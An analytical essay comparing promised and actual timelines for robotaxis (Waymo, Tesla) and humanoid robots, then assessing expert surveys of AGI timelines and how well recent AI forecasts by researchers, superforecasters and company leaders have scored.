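By the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel (El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026)). They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo compiles these figures itself, but it compares its cars with police data from the same streets, so the difference isn't simply due to easier roads.

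Tesla's service is much smaller. It began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and a few cars started carrying passengers without one in January 2026. By November, Tesla had unsupervised cars in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, while its San Francisco cars still had safety drivers. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026), the company reported nearly 2 million unsupervised miles in total; Waymo covers that distance in under four days.

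In January 2026 Musk forecast that driverless Teslas would probably cover 25% to 50% of the US before 2027, if regulators approved. With less than a month left, Tesla is far short of that.

### Why cars took so long

Serious accidents are rare, so it takes a lot of driving to show that a car is safe. About one person dies for every 80 million miles that Americans drive. A company has to run its driverless cars for about 240 million miles, even if nobody dies, to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Waymo's total passed 240 million miles in the spring of 2026, 17 years after Google started the project.

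Rare situations can also cause trouble without hurting anyone. On 20 December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests at once that some cars blocked junctions while waiting for answers. This system had worked well in smaller power cuts.

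Fixing such problems can take several attempts. In November 2026 California banned Waymo from its freeways after three cars drove into an active construction zone and another tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that similar incidents happened in May. Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in every city.

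Another cause of delay is the gap between a good demonstration and a car that needs no supervision. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls attending a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. In 2012 he rode in one of Google's cars on a Californian freeway. The public could not take a driverless ride until 2020.

A rough calculation shows why self-driving cars take so long to get from an impressive demonstration to matching human drivers' safety. A car that makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles will complete a ten-mile demonstration without one about 99 times in 100. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have a crash with injuries about once every 265,000 miles. A company that doubled the distance between mistakes every year would need about eight years to get from 1,000 miles to 265,000.

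Regulators have closed services as well as delayed them. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. But regulation explains less of Tesla's delay than Musk's frequent references to regulatory approval suggest. Since 2017 Texas law had allowed driverless cars without a special permit, but Tesla had no robotaxi there until 2025.

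Removing the driver saves less money than one might expect. Waymo employs remote staff and cleaners, and pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. The cars also spend much of their time driving to the next customer. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Fares have to cover the cost of those miles too.

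### The record of Optimus

Tesla announced its humanoid robot in August 2021, when a dancer in a robot costume appeared on stage. Tesla has since given many dates for the robot.

| Stated | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Met in September 2022 |
| April 2022 | Ready for production in 2023 | Production line started in October 2026, nearly three years late |
| June 2024 | More than 1,000 robots in Tesla's factories in 2025 | Just under 800 installed, by Counterpoint's estimate |
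| July 2024 | "High production" for other companies, hopefully in 2026 | Missed; first outside deliveries now due in late 2027 |
| Early 2025 | 5,000 to 10,000 robots built in 2025 | Probably under 1,000 |
| March 2025 | About 50,000 built in 2026 | Almost certainly missed |
| April 2026 | Production to start in late July or August | October, about two months late |
| October 2026 | A video of tasks the robot was not programmed to do, within "a month or two" | Due by 21 December |

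The 2025 estimate comes from Counterpoint Research, which credited Tesla with nearly 5% of the 16,000 humanoids installed worldwide that year. Even if the estimate is right, those robots were doing little work. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories were not yet using it in any material way.

That month he also warned that early production would be "agonizingly slow" because nearly every part and process was new, though he expected it to eventually become "insanely fast". *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts this warning with his earlier, faster timelines. The warning was a better forecast than most of those in the table. When the Fremont line started in October, Tesla called it an "Early Ramp" and set no production target in its quarterly update (*Tesla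 Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, EconoTimes, 2026).

Tesla plans to lease its first batches of Optimus robots for outside customers to factories and warehouses, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*. Musk defended the latest delay by saying it would make no sense to sell a robot that breaks after a few weeks (Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase*).

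Tesla's demonstrations made its Optimus robot look more capable than it was. In a January 2024 video of Optimus folding a shirt, viewers noticed an operator's gloved hand at the edge of the picture making the same movements. Remote operators also helped the robots that mingled with guests at a Tesla event that October. In December 2025 an Optimus fell over backwards in Miami, and its hand movements as it fell started another argument about whether Tesla's robots were remotely controlled, according to the German investor article *Tesla Aktie*.

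### Other humanoid makers

Agility Robotics said in September 2023 that customers would receive its first Digit robots in 2024, and it kept that promise. By June 2024 the logistics company GXO was using some to move plastic crates in a warehouse near Atlanta. The job was narrow and repetitive, and people mostly stayed out of the robots' way.

Promises about home robots have turned out worse. In March 2025 Bernt Børnich of 1X planned to test the company's robots in a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of the year. In October 1X was taking orders for first deliveries in 2026, which suggests it missed that target.

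Brett Adcock said in February 2025 that Figure would begin testing its robot in homes that year. The company may have run small tests on time, but its trial in 30 rented homes did not take place until September 2026. Adcock also spoke of shipping 100,000 robots over four years, a period that ends in early 2029. Omdia estimated that Figure shipped about 150 in 2025.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

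On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, and he has promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. He thinks they have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. For example, he said electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, which many people found pessimistic at the time. In 2025 their share was under 8.5%.

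This format favours pessimists. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2028" is correct if it happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. Brooks is wrong only when progress is faster than he expects, so his high score shows that he rarely underestimated progress, but not that he knew when things would happen.

His clearest mistake was about Waymo. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but by the start of 2025 San Francisco had one that he said "looks and feels like this". He marks the prediction as neither right nor wrong, because remote staff help the cars and the cars don't always stop exactly where he wants. Those limits are real, but his scoring is generous for a prediction that was about eight years too pessimistic.

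He also failed to foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 launches, which grew by 38% a year for eight years. In January 2024 he warned of a possible new AI winter and told readers to "Get your thick coats now" (Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024)), but it has not come in the nearly three years since.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks declared in July 2026 that seven of his predictions were correct, before their dates had arrived. One was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He reasoned that Waymo would be in about ten cities at the end of 2026 and could not grow fivefold in a year. But Waymo has already gone from five cities to 15. If it triples again in 2027, it will be in 45, so Brooks will probably be right, though by a smaller margin than he expected.

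Brooks's robot predictions have been safer. He predicted that before 2026 no lab would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, and that there would be no affordable product before 2035. In July he complained that the homes in humanoid videos were film sets. Two months later Figure ran a test in real houses, but it covered chores rather than the ability to handle steps and narrow gaps. Brooks also predicts that robot hands in commercial use will remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036.

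### Do delays shrink near the end?

A forecaster can predict shorter and shorter waits without becoming more accurate. In 2015 and 2016, Musk usually said full autonomy was two or three years away. Then, every year from 2019 to 2023, he said Teslas would be able to drive themselves by the end of that year.

Delays have been much shorter when a company already had a working product and needed only to make more of it or offer it in new places. Tesla reached its target of 5,000 Model 3 cars a week about six months late. Production of its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, started on time in April 2026, though very slowly. Waymo planned to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and beat its target by half.

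The Optimus production line fits this pattern, since it started only about two months after the date Musk gave in April. But that was a promise about manufacturing. His forecast that Optimus will be useful by late 2027 depends on what the robot can do, and his promises about what cars would be able to do slipped by years.

### Could humanoids do better than cars?

Humanoids have some advantages over self-driving cars. Many of a humanoid's mistakes do little harm, because a robot that drops a towel can pick it up again. A robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts could be very useful in a warehouse, but if Waymo's taxis crashed once in 1,000 rides, they would have about 500 crashes a week.

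Companies can also make money from robots before the robots can work without human help. A warehouse robot that needs a person's help for a few minutes an hour can still do most of an hour's work, whereas a supervised robotaxi saves no money because its safety driver costs as much as a taxi driver. Humanoid makers are starting with much better AI than Google had in 2012.

The physical problem is harder for humanoids than for cars, though. Brooks points out that driving uses three controls (steering, power and brakes), while a humanoid has around 80 joints to coordinate. Roads have lanes, signs and rules that most drivers follow, but every kitchen is different. The car was a mature product long before anyone tried to automate it, whereas Tesla is still redesigning the hands of Optimus. Chris Walti, who led the Optimus team until 2022, considers humanoids "multiple orders of magnitude" harder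 than self-driving cars. He now runs a company that makes other kinds of factory robot, so he has an interest in saying so.

These differences suggest that humanoids will arrive on schedule more often in fenced-off factory and warehouse jobs than in homes. Musk said at Davos that by the end of 2027 the public would be able to buy an Optimus that does almost anything. If that slips by two to three years, as the first driverless taxi services did, sales will begin between the end of 2029 and the end of 2030. A longer delay is more likely, because those taxis had one task and started in a few carefully mapped suburbs.

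## What do expert panels forecast, and how accurate have recent forecasts been?

Most large surveys of researchers and forecasters put human-level AI in the 2040s or later, well after the dates company heads give. But most of these researchers and forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest answers about AGI. AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the newest survey, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises the results. The website Metaculus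 combines forecasts that anyone can submit.

| Who answered | When | Event | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
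| About 1,800 Metaculus users | By July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users | By July 2026 | General AI | October 2032 |

### What the institute asked

The institute defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much as the people it replaces.

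The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree, the experts give a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, with even odds by roughly 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers, but they show that the typical expert thinks AGI in the late 2020s is unlikely.

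Panellists were also predicting each other's opinions, and some may expect their colleagues to take years to accept that AGI has arrived. This kind of question is easy to misreport. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report on the panel after critics found that it had misdescribed the answers to one such question.

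### Every task or every occupation?

AI Impacts' two dates are 56 years apart, although they describe almost the same event. The gap was wider in the previous survey, which questioned 2,778 researchers (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The journal version of that paper gives 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation.

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because the instructions to researchers, quoted in Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey*, were to "think feasibility, not adoption". Physical work doesn't explain it either, because both questions cover it.

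AI Impacts isn't sure why the answers differ so much, according to Portfolio. People may treat "every task" as an abstract question about intelligence, but picture a nurse or an electrician at work when asked about "every occupation". As a result, the same survey can be cited for a date as early as 2047 or as late as 2116.

AI Impacts asks its question in two ways because earlier surveys showed that people answer the two versions differently. It gives some people a year and asks for the probability, and gives others a probability and asks for the year.

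To turn thousands of answers into one date, AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require judgement. For example, if three researchers give a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by 2030, 2040 and 2150 respectively, the median date is 2040 but the mean is 2073.

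The medians also don't show how likely researchers think early dates are. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast had a median of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but it gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027.

### Why company leaders give earlier dates

Strict definitions explain part of the difference. The institute would not count a system that outperformed most professionals as AGI if it cost 20 times as much as they do, or if its developer used it only internally.

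But the institute's standard is in one way lower than those of the most confident forecasters, because its AGI has to beat nine professionals out of ten, while top-expert-dominating AI has to beat the best. The AI Futures Project still gives that harder milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. Waiting for prices to fall and colleagues to agree might add several years, but hardly 20, so most of the gap between the forecasts must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

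AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 was among the best models available. The top score on Epoch's index has since risen by about 25 points, compared with 16.5 points in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1. The surveys' median forecast for when AI could do every task had already been moving earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

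The institute's experts answered more recently, though about six months before METR's study of Anthropic, which surprised some specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz thinks many of those who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same trend.

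The surveys also reach few people at the companies building the most advanced models. AI Impacts finds researchers through their publications, and these companies publish less than they used to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) describes a 2025 survey in which only 63 of the 277 experts were computer scientists. The others were economists, industry professionals and think-tank staff.

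Where researchers work seems to affect what they expect. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. Company staff see newer models, but they also have more reason to believe in their employer's plans.

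Survey forecasts can be too early or too late if the people who answer differ from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, however, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI earlier than others and were less likely to take part. Grace's *FAQ* concludes that their lower response rate made the overall date slightly too late. She considers the survey's methods strong for its field but advises treating the dates as rough estimates.

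A smaller survey from October 2026 shows how much the answers depend on the definition. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Only 5.9% thought superintelligence existed. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that about 70% thought superintelligence would require a fundamental breakthrough.

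### The model car in Metaculus's definition

Metaculus's two dates are about four years apart, partly because the later one requires a robot. To count as general AI for the later date, a single system must direct a robot to assemble an intricate model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, and score highly on tests of general knowledge and programming.

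The "weakly general" system doesn't need a robot body. It has to pass an easier Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and learn to play the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The best models of 2026 could probably do most of this. The August 2028 date may therefore partly reflect when forecasters expect somebody to try one system on this odd set of tests.

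Current models can probably also pass the knowledge and programming tests in the harder definition. The robot task and the longer Turing test therefore probably explain most of the gap, although the published dates don't show how much each contributes. Since the system has to meet every requirement, forecasters who give it even odds of doing so by October 2032 must give the robot task at least even odds by then. But a robot that can build a model car might still be unable to clean an unfamiliar bathroom.

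### How recent forecasts have scored

The Forecasting Research Institute scored a tournament it ran in 2022. Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). The table draws on all three and adds two claims by company leaders.

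| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | It did in July 2025 |
| Experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | It did in July 2025 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026 |
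| Benjamin Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
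| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human in 2025 | Did not happen |

In the 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts worked on the questions in several stages over four months (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The institute scored each group by how much probability it had given to what later happened.

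Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen about once in every 43 cases, so a low probability isn't necessarily a mistake even when the event happens. But the tournament's forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH, a benchmark of school competition mathematics. Superforecasters had given the eventual result a 9.3% chance and experts 21.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) called the Olympiad result "even more surprising".

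The institute's newer panel has also been too cautious. In spring 2026 its experts expected the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure, already close to the panel's forecasts for December.

The panel's experts gave even odds that this horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters gave the same odds for 2028. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching eight would take about 2.4 doublings. It would get there in early 2027 if it doubled every four months, or in autumn 2027 if it doubled every seven. The experts' forecast thus implied a sharp slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*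 acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that in 2025 the panel's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by 2040. The corresponding figure for 2030 was 20%, according to Bazir. About a year after the experts answered, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids.

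Mathematicians may take years to confirm that result. The later claim about the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, comes with a Lean proof that a computer can check. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If either result holds up, AI will have passed the panel's milestone well before most experts expected.

### Which group did best?

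Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. He thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

Amodei's forecast about code can be used to test this rule. The longer of his two deadlines was six months, so under the rule he has until September 2026. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing over 80% of the code it added to its products and systems. The company may have reached 90% by September, but AI developers adopt these tools unusually early, and Amodei did not limit his forecast to his own company. He also expected AI to write essentially all code within a year, which did not happen.

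Musk's misses were worse. In both 2020 and 2024, he forecast that AI would surpass people by the end of 2025. By then, models could win mathematics competitions, but the longest time horizons METR had measured were only a few hours. His forecasts show that Todd's ranking works best for claims about particular abilities a few months ahead and is much less informative about the broad claim that AI will surpass people at everything.

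Todd had taken a side in the debate he was scoring, so he had an interest in showing that the sceptics were wrong. But many of the forecasts were answers to the institute's questions, written before anyone knew the results, which limited how selective he could be. He also scored himself harshly, reporting that two of his five formal forecasts missed his stated range, both because he had expected much slower progress. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027.

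He gives two reasons for these mistakes. First, in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he had misunderstood how benchmark scores rise. They tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a test can look almost impossible until shortly before models score highly on it.

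### How the AI Futures Project graded itself

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the speed of real progress with that in the scenario *AI 2027*. If something took twice as long as in the scenario, its pace was 0.5. For example, the scenario had the leading AI company reaching a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, so a simple count from publication gives a pace of roughly a third.

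In February 2026 they estimated that progress on all the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They got this figure by averaging categories of prediction, and preferred it to the 75% they got by averaging the individual predictions. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

People tend to be generous when they grade their own forecasts, especially for descriptions such as agents that are "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice. It is some reassurance that the project chose the less flattering average and publishes its data so that others can check. One poor result may also have been partly due to flaws in the test. OpenAI later found faulty checks in about 16% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so 85% was close to the highest score a model could fairly have earned.

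In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 70–90%, superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and spring 2029. These dates assume that the rest of the scenario is as accurate as the part that can already be checked. But the first 18 months mostly required existing trends to continue, whereas the final year depends on AI taking over AI research.

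### Do these scores carry over to superintelligence?

The recent results are not fully independent of each other. Scores in mathematics and programming, time horizons and AI companies' revenue all rose quickly because models kept improving at the post-2024 rate. Anyone who guessed in early 2025 that this rate would last would have done well on almost every question. Doing well on ten such questions is therefore closer to making one good guess than ten, and it doesn't show that a forecaster can tell when the trend will end.

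Many forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities were right about its economic effects. Todd notes that most expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. Someone who overestimated both AI's abilities and its effects would have been more accurate about benchmarks but less accurate about the economy.

Short-term accuracy may also be a poor guide to long-term judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found no clear relation between how well people forecast near-term events and how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, so following the most accurate forecasters would not have settled the disagreement about that risk.

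Mathematics offers some evidence that benchmark results can predict more important achievements. There turned out to be only a small gap between answering hard questions with known solutions, as in FrontierMath, and discovering something new, though Todd had expected a large one. This makes it more plausible that AI will master other kinds of research soon after it masters the related benchmarks, at least where a computer can check the answer.

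Naam found the opposite in everyday research at OpenAI and Google, where agents managed much shorter tasks than their benchmark scores implied. Much of that research can't be checked quickly and reliably. A superintelligence would have to excel at this work as well as mathematics, so the panels could greatly underestimate progress in mathematics and still be closer to the truth about superintelligence than the company leaders are.

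### Forecasts about robots

The institute has surveyed its panel about robotics, but its AGI definition covers only non-physical work, so its 2050 date isn't a forecast for robots. AI Impacts' dates do include physical work, since "every task" includes jobs such as plumbing.

In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, AI researchers' median estimate was that AI would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop employee by about 2022. That was at least four years too optimistic, since Figure's robot still needed more than five minutes to fold four towels in September 2026. AI researchers may also have erred in the other direction, as their 2024 forecast for a famous mathematical problem could prove 28 years too late.

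Market analysts have underestimated humanoid robot shipments. But few of the robots shipped work in factories or warehouses, so these underestimates don't show that robots will do general work sooner than forecast.

Todd's rule for company leaders also shouldn't be applied to robots, because it is based on 18 months of progress in software. The rule would turn a promise for the end of 2027 into a date no later than mid-2030. But Musk's promises about self-driving cars slipped by much more than a factor of three, and a home robot has to handle the cloth and clutter that researchers misjudged in 2016.
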